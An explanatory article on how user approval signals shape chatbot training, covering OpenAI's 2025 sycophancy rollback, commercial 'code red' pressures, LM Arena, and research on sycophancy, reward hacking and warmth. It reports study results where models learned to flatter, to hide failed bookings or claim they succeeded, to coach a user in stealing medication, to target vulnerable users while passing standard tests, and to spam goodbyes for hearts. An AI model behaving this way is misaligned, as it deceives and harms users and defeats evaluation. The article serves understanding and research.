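# Commercial emergencies and the training of chatbots for user approval

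## How does user approval enter a chatbot's training?

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude runs on a large language model, a program that has learned to predict text by training on an enormous collection of writing. At this stage, the model may answer a question or continue it with more questions, because both are plausible text. Companies therefore train the model further, in a stage called post-training, to shape how it behaves. They decide how blunt the chatbot should be, what it should refuse, how it should respond to someone in distress, and how much its users' likes and dislikes should influence these behaviors.

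Users constantly show what they like and dislike by clicking a thumbs up or thumbs down, picking one of two answers, and coming back the next day or not. The data cost little and often point to real faults. But people also like some answers that are false or bad for them, and a company that is losing customers has a motive to rely on whatever keeps them. The fullest public record of how these pressures combine comes from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in 2025.

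### Post-training, step by step

OpenAI described its training procedure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published in May 2025, days after it withdrew an update that had caused GPT-4o to flatter users. The procedure begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate a broad set of ideal answers written by people or existing models. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring answers less likely.

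People cannot give a score, or reward signal, to every answer a model writes during training, so companies usually train a second model, the reward model, to predict the score a person would give. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the use of three reward models at Meta. Two learned to score helpfulness and safety from the choices of expert annotators. The third learned to predict whether an ordinary user of the Meta AI chatbot would react to an answer with a heart emoji.

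OpenAI's training signals cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they fit the Model Spec, the company's public document on how its models should behave. The company wrote that the choice of signals and their relative weights shape the resulting behavior. It has not published the weights, in the Model Spec or elsewhere, so outsiders cannot tell how heavily user approval counts in practice. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Spec as a target for behavior, not a training recipe. The Spec does include a commitment to optimize answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site".

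A small invented example shows why the weights matter so much. Suppose there are only two signals, quality and approval, and that

reward = quality + w × approval

where w is the weight on approval. A user has shown the chatbot a weak business plan. A frank answer scores 0.8 on quality and 0.5 on approval. A flattering answer scores 0.6 on quality and 0.9 on approval.

| Weight on approval (w) | Reward for the frank answer | Reward for the flattering answer | Winner |
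|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.87 | Frank |
| 0.5 | 1.05 | 1.05 | Tie |
| 0.7 | 1.15 | 1.23 | Flattering |

The frank answer leads by 0.2 on quality and trails by 0.4 on approval, so the two answers tie when approval has half the weight of quality (0.2 ÷ 0.4 = 0.5). Raising the weight above that makes the flattering answer score higher, even if nobody changes the quality signal or tells the model to flatter. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for its April 2025 update, which added a reward signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It said the update's changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

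The tipping point also depends on the prompt. If the flattering answer led by only 0.1 on approval, w would have to reach 2 for that answer to win; if it led by 0.8, w would have to reach only 0.25. A weight that does no harm on recipes and spreadsheets can therefore favor flattery where people most want to hear that they are right. Real training is messier than this sum, because the reward shifts probabilities rather than picking a winner outright, there are more than two signals, and Han and colleagues paired each of theirs with its own set of prompts.

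### Four routes from approval to behavior

The reward is one of four ways in which approval can shape the chatbot that people get, and the most direct, because it acts on the model throughout reinforcement learning. It can also use data other than thumbs clicks. In a Wall Street Journal report that Low (2025) reposted as *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, Sam Schechner and colleagues wrote that OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of answers, which ChatGPT showed them millions of times a day. Staff called the method LUPO, for "local user preference optimization".

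User approval also enters when a company chooses which model to release. OpenAI trains several candidates for an update and puts them through capability tests, safety tests and hands-on sessions with its own experts. It then gives the promising ones to a small share of users in an A/B test, which compares them with users who keep the old version. The company looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between side-by-side answers, and patterns of use. By April 2025, the rate at which people came back daily or weekly had become an important measure, according to *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) in the New York Times. One candidate stood out in that month's test because users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it each day.

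Retention, the share of users who come back within a day, week or month, can decide which model a company releases without being used as a reward. A company might train ten candidates on identical reward signals but slightly different data, release the one with the best retention, and start the next update from that model. After five rounds, selection would have pushed the model toward retention, although no training run used a retention score. The company could truthfully deny training on engagement even though it used engagement to choose its models. Selection has a weaker effect than a reward because it is limited to the differences the candidates happen to show, but it is easier to set up. Han and colleagues cautioned that very long-term signals such as retention are much harder to capture in a reward model, because they may have little to do with any particular answer.

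A company can also change the system prompt, a set of instructions it places ahead of every conversation. A line asking for a friendlier or more supportive persona changes the chatbot's manner within hours without changing the trained model. In April 2025, OpenAI edited the prompt as a stopgap to tone down the flattery before it had finished restoring the older model. A company can change the model and the prompt at the same time, which makes their effects hard to tell apart from outside. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI training, pointed out that OpenAI had updated both that month.

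Lastly, managers can set staff a growth target. In October 2025 OpenAI gave its employees the goal of raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Such a target can affect a model only indirectly, through rewards, releases and prompts. It may change which experiments engineers propose, which candidate models they champion and how they treat a doubtful test result. OpenAI had said in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people got done what they came for, though it also tracked whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly as a sign of usefulness.

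### What the signals miss

User signals are data on what users like or do, and each kind leaves something out. Clicks and emoji are rare. Han and colleagues found that only about 0.1% of the Meta AI chatbot's messages received a heart. The hearts clustered in emotional chat, recommendations and personal writing, and users often gave them to say goodbye. Their reward model also sometimes gave proper refusals lower scores, because people seldom show approval when a chatbot refuses a request. Clicks also capture only immediate reactions. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the April update, OpenAI conceded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

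Side-by-side choices give more information per click because the user has to compare answers, but they record only which answer looked better at the time. A user who prefers the answer that praises a business plan can't revise that choice if the business later fails.

Conversation length is an even more ambiguous signal. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, used it to evaluate companion chatbots on the Chai Research platform. They trained a reward model on user interactions and used it to reject low-scoring draft replies before the user saw them. Conversations grew by up to 70% in A/B tests, and retention rose by more than 30%. These results count as success for a companion app, but a long conversation with an assistant may mean either that the user is absorbed or that the chatbot has repeatedly failed to answer the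 question.

Return visits come closest to what a business needs, and the quicker signals partly predict them. In Meta's data, a user whose share of heart reactions on the first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% better odds of still being active in the second week. For thumbs up, the odds were 5% better. But users may return because the chatbot is useful or because they have become emotionally reliant on it, meaning unhealthily dependent or attached, and return visits don't show which. Research by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that extended daily use correlated with worse outcomes for users, though this may be because unhappy people use chatbots more.

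Collecting several signals of user approval does not necessarily help, because they can all err in the same direction. Platformer, a technology newsletter, reported on research in which people rated a chatbot's answers more highly, trusted it more and said they were more likely to consult it again if it had endorsed their behavior. A company that compared its thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with users' intention to return would have found that the two agreed because flattery had raised both.

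### LM Arena

The best-known approval test is run in public. LM Arena, which opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and has gone by Arena since January 2026, is a website where anyone can type a prompt, get answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site reveals the names after the vote. Arena's *FAQ* explains that the leaderboard rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons that resembles the Elo ratings of chess. Each model gets a strength score, and the chance that model A beats model B depends on the difference between their scores:

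P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

Two models with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning a vote, and a model that leads by one unit has about a 73% chance. The method finds the scores that best fit all the votes.

Voters partly reward presentation. The French government runs a similar arena, and *compar:IA* (2026), a paper on its data, warns that some voters may not read both answers carefully and may go by length, tone or formatting. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) examined about 137,000 decisive votes from that site and found that bold type and varied vocabulary were the features most consistently correlated with winning. LM Arena has tried to correct for style by adding answer length and formatting to its ranking model. This changed the ranking, but the change does not show whether style had biased the votes or was part of what made an answer good.

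Companies can use the site to choose which models to release. They can enter several unreleased variants under code names and release the one that does best with voters, in effect running an A/B test on another company's users. Arena also earns money by selling evaluations to the same companies. LMArena told its voters that their preferences had already changed how models are trained and which ones get released. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critique of the site's rules, adds that Arena tells companies when testing begins and which alias their model carries, which may make manipulation easier. According to the Journal's report, OpenAI paid close attention to its standing on the site and tracked a "win rate" from similar internal tests.

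### Sycophancy and warmth

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear even when it is untrue or against their interests. Agreement is often correct, and *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) counts only inappropriate agreement as sycophancy. The paper's automated grader first judges whether the user's claim is valid, invalid, contested or impossible to check, then rates the answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. A model is penalized for failing to challenge a claim that needs correction, but not for validating a sound one.

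They applied that measure to 12,759 Chatbot Arena comparisons. Voters preferred the more agreeable answer in 28.4% of cases and the less agreeable one in 19.8%, a gap of 8.6 percentage points, and the rest were ties. The gap rose to 23.4 points when the user had made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter. The preference for agreement was therefore modest overall but strongest in a situation where agreement does harm, much as in the example of the business plan. This preference is not a fixed human trait, since in Community Alignment, a dataset from annotators in five countries, the less agreeable answer led by 2.3 points for the same kind of claim.

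Warmth is a friendly, empathetic manner. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) gives a usable working definition in its experiment's instructions for rewriting answers: express empathy for the person's situation, use caring language, reassure, acknowledge feelings, and keep every fact unchanged. Most of that is compatible with telling someone they are wrong, though "validating their feelings", which is also on the list, is closer to sycophancy. OpenAI's Model Spec lists context-appropriate warmth and the avoidance of sycophancy as separate norms, and *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) tested prompts that combine a request for warmth with a ban on sycophancy. Greater warmth in a chatbot is therefore not in itself evidence of greater sycophancy.

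### Commercial emergencies, and how one would show in training

A commercial emergency is a period in which a company's leaders treat a loss of users, revenue or standing as urgent and redirect staff to address it. Technology companies often call this a "code red". Google declared one over ChatGPT three years before OpenAI declared its own over Google's Gemini 3 in December 2025, according to Goldman (2025) in Fortune. OpenAI grades its alarms by color, with red above orange, according to Search Engine Journal. Its chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told Fortune (2025) that this is a standard practice many businesses use to sharpen focus. OpenAI has used the same color for different kinds of problem. Its code orange in October 2025 was about competition and so fits the definition of a commercial emergency, but its code orange that spring was a safety alarm about sycophancy.

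Four kinds of evidence could show that a commercial emergency changed how a company trains its models. Leaders' stated orders are the easiest to find, since memos leak. These orders establish what leaders wanted but can be vague about how to achieve it. In December 2025, for example, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for "better use of user signals". Engineers could have responded by giving user approval more weight in training, or by cleaning the data and keeping the weight the same.

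A changed weight, such as w going from 0.3 to 0.7, would be the most direct proof, but no company publishes the weights behind a live product. Han and colleagues did publish theirs (0.7 for helpfulness, 0.3 for safety, and 0, 0.1 or 0.3 for heart reactions), but only for an experiment. Even close observers have to guess at the weights in live products. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, was surprised to gather from OpenAI's May post that the company had apparently never used thumbs data in this way before. The Journal's sources described heavy training on side-by-side choices well before that. Both accounts can be true because thumbs data and side-by-side choices are different signals, but neither account includes a number.

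Release decisions leave more evidence. A company may move a launch forward, skip a test, or release a model despite its own testers' objections. Any of these can show that urgency lowered the company's standards for release, though a rushed model may not flatter users.

Outsiders can measure a change in a model's behavior by asking it the same questions before and after, but the cause is harder to identify. In its early assessment of the April 2025 update, OpenAI said that user feedback, memory and fresher data may each have contributed. A new system prompt can also produce a similar shift without any training. If a model was already flattering users before the company declared an emergency, the emergency cannot have caused the flattery.

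## What happens to a model trained on user feedback?

Companies keep secret how much weight they give user approval in training, but researchers who train a model themselves can increase that weight, hold everything else fixed and measure the result. Some have done this with simulated users, and Meta has done it on a live chatbot. Earlier researchers examined whether the people companies pay to compare answers already favor agreement in their choices.

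### What raters reward

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta with questions that many later studies reuse. When the researchers challenged an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When the user hinted at a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, even if the user said they were unsure. The assistants also gave warmer feedback on a poem or an argument when the user said they had written it.

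All five assistants had learned partly from human feedback, so the team examined some of that feedback, using 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers picked the more helpful answer in each pair. GPT-4 labeled each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature affected the choice. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors that an answer would be chosen. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Truthfulness also raised that chance.

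The team then tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. They collected 266 common misconceptions and used the model to score answers that endorsed each one and answers that corrected it. A persuasive endorsement scored higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions the endorsement won in 45% of cases. Crowdworkers also usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The test was severe because the endorsements were the best of 4,096 attempts and the crowdworkers could not look anything up. However, the crowdworkers did not hold the misconceptions themselves, as people who click thumbs up in ChatGPT often do.

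Optimizing for this reward model's scores had mixed effects. As reinforcement learning progressed, Claude 2 gave more biased feedback and repeated users' mistakes more often. But when the researchers drew up to 32 answers from an older model and kept the one the reward model scored highest, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured decreased. Claude 2 was already somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning, so earlier training must have contributed.

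Bhattacharjee and colleagues later applied their measure of inappropriate agreement to HH-RLHF. The preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 14.5 points for valid factual claims and only 3.4 for invalid claims about moral or personal matters. Much of the apparent preference for flattery in this dataset may therefore be a preference for answers that agree when they should. A reward model trained on the data could still learn to reward agreement in general, including agreement with false claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but did not train a model on the data to test it.

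### How training amplifies a small preference

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out mathematically when such a preference grows during training. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) In the standard setup, training seeks a high reward but pays a penalty for moving the model far from where it started. The ideal solution to that trade-off has a simple form:

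new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

Here β is the optimization pressure, meaning how hard training pushes toward high rewards. Now take a prompt that contains a false claim and split the possible answers into those that agree and those that correct the user. Let p be the share that agree before training. Let A be the average of e^(β × reward) among the agreeing answers, C the same average among the corrections, and Z the average over all answers. Then

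change in the share that agree = p × (1 − p) × (A − C) / Z

Agreement rises if A is larger than C and falls if A is smaller. Suppose a model agrees with a false claim in 20% of its answers, and every agreeing answer scores one point more than every correction. Training raises the share to 40% with β at 1 and to 65% with β at 2. If the model had started at only 1%, the same rewards would raise the share to 2.7% and 6.9%. A model that has learned the facts well has much less agreement for training to amplify.

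The example also suggests that a company under pressure could get a more sycophantic model without raising the weight on approval. Optimizing harder for a reward that already favors agreement would have the same effect.

Whether the reward favors agreement or correction depends on comparisons between an answer that agrees with the user and one that corrects them. It is determined by the agreeing answer's average log-odds (the logarithm of its chance of winning divided by its chance of losing), not by how often it wins. For example, suppose ten agreeing answers are each compared with the same correction. Nine win 60% of the time, and the tenth, which is absurd, wins only 1% of the time. The nine contribute about 0.41 each and the tenth about −4.6, so the average is slightly negative and the reward favors correction, even though agreement usually won. A finding that raters mostly prefer agreement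 is therefore not enough to predict what training will do.

These results assume unlimited comparison data, a reward model that can fit the data, and training that reaches the ideal solution. The rule about average log-odds holds only for gentle optimization. Under strong optimization, a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores can reverse the direction of the effect.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favor agreement with a user's mistake. They took factual questions to which a user had added a wrong belief, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreeing answers got the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers then had a model draft several answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of drafts increased, sycophancy rose on prompts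 where the reward models favored agreement and fell on the others. This could explain why Sharma and colleagues saw some kinds of sycophancy grow and others shrink.

Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that sycophancy grows more when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, because that person may believe a mistake in the prompt. They have not tested this. If they are right, training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks should be riskier than training on the judgments of independent raters, since nearly every click comes from the person who wrote the prompt.

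They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false claim, just large enough to keep agreement at its starting level. In the example above, the penalty would be one point. The method requires a program that can reliably detect when an answer endorses a false belief, which is hard when the belief is only implied. The team proved that this is the smallest correction that works but did not train a model with it.

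### Simulated users

A model trained on user feedback may have a great deal of information about the person scoring it, from the user's messages and any notes the product keeps, whereas a model trained on paid raters' judgments usually has none. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied how a model uses that information. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already gone through safety training, and had other language models play the users.

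At the start of each round of training, simulated users talked with the model and rated its answers from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down. They then trained the model to produce more answers like the first group and fewer like the second, using Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which can learn from separate good and bad examples. They did this for four kinds of conversation, repeating the rounds until the ratings stopped rising.

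| Setting | What earned a high rating | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful wish, such as gambling or theft | Encourage the user, sometimes with practical tips |
| Ticket booking | Not mentioning that the booking tool had failed | Claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on a risky choice | The user making the choice and enjoying it | Leave out the drawbacks |
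| Political questions | Agreement with the user's politics | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds, although the original model had behaved well in nearly all of these conversations. In one example, a pharmacist with a lottery addiction considers selling medication from work to pay for tickets. The trained model called the plan a temporary loan and advised her to watch the inventory so that nobody would notice. The team found similar changes in Google's Gemma 2 models, including the largest, which has 27 billion parameters.

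In those runs every simulated user was willing to reward bad behavior, which is unrealistic for therapy-style chats. The team therefore repeated that setting with two kinds of users. A minority rated harmful encouragement highly, and notes that the model could read described them as gullible or dependent. The rest were independent and rated such encouragement poorly. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to get the most approval from both groups by encouraging the vulnerable users' harmful wishes and giving everyone else appropriate advice.

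In follow-up tests with an even mix of users, the model learned to target people whose notes implied that their favorite color was red as readily as it had learned to target people whose notes mentioned gullibility. When the opening messages were identical and the model had to work out from the conversation who it was talking to, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of conversations with other users.

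Such targeting is hard to spot in averages. If 2% of users were vulnerable and a model harmed all of them and nobody else, its overall rate of harmful conversations would rise by only two percentage points. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to distinguish the trained models from the original, even when the researchers had trained on vulnerable users alone. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained and original models' scores did not differ at all.

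The researchers tried two remedies. First, they mixed safety examples into every round, up to 75% of the training data. The harmful behavior in therapy-style chats persisted, but the models scored better on the standard tests, which could falsely reassure a company.

The second remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini judge the conversations and remove the harmful ones before training. The team tried a general instruction, a written set of principles and a five-point scale of harm, as well as using the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but none of these versions was clearly best. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model instead learned to steer users away from booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The judge missed much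 of this, even though its input included the failed booking and instructions to treat hidden errors as deception. In the therapy and political settings, the judge caught most of the bad conversations, but the model learned harmful behavior from the borderline ones that remained.

Experiments with simulated users can show that this kind of training teaches a model to find and exploit people who reward harmful answers, but not how many such people there are. Williams and colleagues picked settings where they expected trouble, made the booking tool fail every time, and had risky choices turn out pleasantly. User ratings were also the only reward in the basic experiment, whereas companies combine them with signals for quality and safety. The conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, so no traveler could come back to complain after arriving at the airport without a ticket. Longer-term feedback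 might discourage some of these tricks, but when the researchers tried conversations of up to ten exchanges, their training method became unstable. They argue that the result matters if even a small share of real users would reward harmful answers, and the 2% experiment supports this.

### Experiments on live products

The best evidence from real users is the Meta AI experiment by Han and colleagues. They trained three versions of the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model and varied only the weight on a reward model that predicted heart reactions. Each version then answered at least a million prompts in an A/B test.

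| Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

Approval rose only slightly in absolute terms, with hearts going from 0.1% of messages to 0.128% at the highest weight. At a weight of 0.1, the gain is also uncertain, with a plausible range from under 1% to about 19%. Safety violations, which Meta measured on prompts designed to provoke them, rose by 1.4 points at a weight of 0.1 and stayed level at the highest weight. Helpfulness fell by 4% at a weight of 0.1 and by 16% at the highest weight.

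Meta kept the weight on safety at 0.3 throughout, but adding a third reward cut safety's share of the total weight from 30% to 23%. Han and colleagues explain the losses similarly, saying that the more training optimizes for hearts, the less it can improve anything else. A company could truthfully say it had not lowered the weight on a safety-relevant training target and still end up with a less safe model.

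The goodbyes are an example of reward hacking, in which a model finds an easy way to score well without doing what its makers intended. Messages with "bye" were twice as likely as others to get a heart. At a weight of 0.3, the model sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was still talking. Both heart-trained versions sounded more cheerful than the baseline and asked about half as many follow-up questions. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

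None of this is direct evidence of sycophancy, since the published measures do not include agreement with false claims. But the reward model for hearts was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, which is a warning sign because it could do little to stop the trained model from pleasing users with falsehoods. Han and colleagues suggest counting hearts only when an answer is already helpful, so that unhelpful answers get no credit for charm.

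A different user signal can push a model in the opposite direction. Irvine and colleagues counted a companion chatbot's reply as engaging if the user wrote back. Under that rule, a farewell is one of the worst replies a chatbot can give, because it invites the user to leave. Conversations grew longer as the team trained the reward model on more data, and were about 50% longer with 24 million examples. The team did not measure honesty or the user's welfare.

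Meta's later work on social characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger covers a longer period. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions, eight of which came after the public launch in July 2024. Seven of those eight increased engagement in week-long A/B tests. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth (how regularly people engaged) and 19.4% in depth (how much active users engaged).

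Meta mainly rewarded the characters based on which of two replies trained annotators found more engaging. It also built models to predict thumbs clicks, hearts and whether users would continue, but found these signals noisy even after heavy filtering. It used only two of them, thumbs up and continuing, to select training examples. Nie and colleagues describe using them directly as rewards as an open research problem.

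Version 12, the one failure, was optimized too strongly for the reward model. On conversations drawn from users, the reward model scored its replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, but on Meta's internal conversations the figure was only 43.7%. The results with real users were in line with the lower figure, as depth of engagement fell by 2.9%. Version 12 also used far more emoji. Meta afterwards tried to keep the share of replies on which the reward model favored a new version below 65%. This gives a company a business reason not to optimize too strongly for a reward, but the limit guards against a chatbot that fails to please users and would not catch one that pleases them by misleading them.

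### What user feedback gets right

OpenAI used thumbs data in 2025 because it reasoned that a thumbs down usually means something went wrong, and Meta's data give that some support. New Meta AI users whose share of thumbs-down ratings was ten percentage points higher on the first day had 7% lower odds of still being active in the second week. Users gave some hearts to factual answers they believed were correct. Over the 15 versions of Meta's characters, needless refusals in user conversations fell from more than 20% to under 5%, and preachy replies also became less common. Expert raters may miss or encourage faults like these, so a company that ignored its users would lose useful information. But a company can't tell from a thumbs down alone whether the answer was wrong or merely unwelcome.

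Dropping user feedback would not remove sycophancy either. Shapira and colleagues see a case for feedback based on written rules or AI judges, which could avoid the biases of human raters, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that AI judges can bring in a similar bias. They asked Claude Opus to write grading instructions for 20 appealing values, such as empathy and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for supportiveness rewarded answers that validated the user's views and penalized answers that challenged them. The team then trained a small Llama model on each set of instructions and, for comparison, on instructions favoring the opposite value.

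After 1,000 training steps, the models trained to favor these values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for models trained to favor the opposite values and 37.9% for models trained with a neutral judge. The gap was widest for supportiveness, at six percentage points. The researchers had chosen the 20 values because they expected them to cause problems. Among 20 values chosen at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it. The experiment shows that a well-meant instruction can encourage flattery, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in real products.

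Personalization had a larger effect and required no training. When the same team placed a one-paragraph profile of the user before a question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 points across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The profiles were synthetic, so the figures do not measure ordinary use, but they do mean that a company could make its chatbot more sycophantic by adding a memory feature, without changing the training reward.

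### The dispute over measurement

Some researchers doubt that these studies measure sycophancy at all. *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviews the field and identifies five main methods, each based on a different definition of sycophancy. In one, researchers give the model a description of the user and check whether its answers shift, which may confuse flattery with reasonable personalization. In another, they ask the model "Are you sure?", which may only show that its answers are unstable. The word "sycophancy" also implies an attempt to win someone's approval, yet none of the reviewed studies measured how people perceived the answers. Batzner and colleagues recommend narrower terms such as "agreeableness bias" unless researchers have tested human perception.

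The objection is stronger against some results than others. A chatbot that praises a poem more warmly because the user wrote it may just be showing tact, but one that withdraws a correct answer under mild pressure leaves the user misinformed, whatever the behavior is called. Bhattacharjee and colleagues avoid part of the problem by counting only inappropriate agreement. Their automated grader matched the majority view of three labelers on 92% of 299 examples, but the labelers were co-authors of the paper rather than ordinary users.

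A survey of users could miss the most effective flattery, because flattery wins trust. Studies also use different methods, so it is unsafe to rank models by comparing percentages across them.

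## Does a warmer chatbot serve its users worse?

In the experiments on user feedback, researchers rewarded approval, and the model learned its own ways of getting it. A company can also train a chatbot directly to be friendly, without any signal of what users like, and expect it to stay as accurate as before. Researchers have tested whether it does. It is harder to test whether users end up worse off, because a slightly less accurate chatbot might still be better company for a lonely person.

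### Training for warmth alone

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, used 1,617 ChatGPT conversations that users had donated to a public dataset. GPT-4o, instructed to preserve the meaning and the facts, rewrote the chatbot's 3,667 answers in a warmer style. The team then trained five models to imitate the rewritten answers: two Llama models (8 and 70 billion parameters), Mistral-Small, a Qwen model (32 billion) and GPT-4o. Human raters confirmed that the trained models sounded warmer. The team first posted the work in July 2025 as *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, and Nature published the final version in April 2026.

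The models then answered questions with checkable answers. Before the training, they got 4% to 35% wrong, depending on the task. Afterwards, their error rates rose by an average of 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than any of these averages.

The team also added a personal remark to each question, or a mistaken belief such as "I think the answer is London" after a question about the capital of France.

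| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and an emotion | 8.9 |
| The question and sadness in particular | 11.9 |
| The question and admiration for the chatbot | 5.2 |
| The question and a false belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

These estimates come from separate statistical models, so small differences between rows mean little. Anger and happiness made no clear difference, but sadness and false beliefs did. The original models also made more mistakes when a user stated a false belief, but the warm models were about 40% more likely than the originals to agree with it.

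The rewritten answers were not supposed to contain new errors, but the team compared only 50 of them with the originals. Ibrahim and her colleagues suggest that people who write warmly are often reluctant to contradict others, so a model that learns the tone may also learn the reluctance. Alternatively, human raters may have rewarded warmth over correctness in the models' earlier training. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

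### What the controls rule out

Further training can damage a model whatever the new data contain. To check for this, the team trained the Qwen model, the larger Llama and GPT-4o on the same conversations, with the answers rewritten in a direct, concise and emotionally neutral "cold" style. The changes in errors ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. Cold models made fewer errors than warm ones throughout, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of the comparisons. The conversations and the training procedure therefore cannot by themselves explain the warm models' additional errors.

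Warm answers were also shorter, averaging 734 characters against 877, but adjusting for length only reduced the average rise in errors from 7.4 points to 7.0. The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest Llama lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. They also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. A company that relied on such tests before release would have found little wrong with most of these models.

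Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the cold control is imperfect because the cold and warm answers may differ in more than warmth. A direct, concise style might improve accuracy by itself. A cleaner comparison would train a model on the same conversations with the original answers unchanged.

*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* compares training on warm answers with training on unaltered ones, using about 16,000 conversations from the same source and three small models of around 8 billion parameters. The unaltered answers did about as much harm as the warm ones, and sometimes more. For example, Llama's score on a test of common misconceptions fell from 74% to 65% with either version. The researchers attribute the declines to training the models on long chats but testing them mostly on single questions.

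Both results can be right. Small models may be easier to damage, and the second team used about ten times as many conversations. In the Nature study, only the smallest model lost general knowledge, and the cold control used larger models, including a commercial one. The evidence that warmth itself causes errors is therefore stronger for the kind of model companies sell. But it comes from one way of training for warmth, and companies may train more carefully.

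### Can a model learn warmth without sycophancy?

The small-model team also built a dataset of 4,803 examples that matched the tests more closely. One version had only warm answers, while the other used a direct tone for mathematics, a professional tone for medicine, a warm tone for emotional support, and a firm tone when a user was seeking agreement. All-warm training did much less damage to mathematics and factual accuracy when it used this matched data.

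The results differed for honesty, which one test measured by checking whether a model under pressure contradicts beliefs it has stated elsewhere. All-warm training lowered the honesty score of all three models, by 9 to 23 points. Training with varied tones lowered it by 6 and 8 points in two models and raised it by 20 in the third. Using warmth only where it fits seems to have partly avoided the loss of honesty seen with all-warm training.

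On the sycophancy test, all-warm training left two models unchanged and slightly improved the third, but the models had almost no room to get worse because they already gave sycophantic answers more than 90% of the time. Varied tones raised Llama's share of non-sycophantic answers, but only from 3.7% to 9.6%. Even with the best of eight prompts, GPT-4o mini still gave sycophantic answers 89% of the time.

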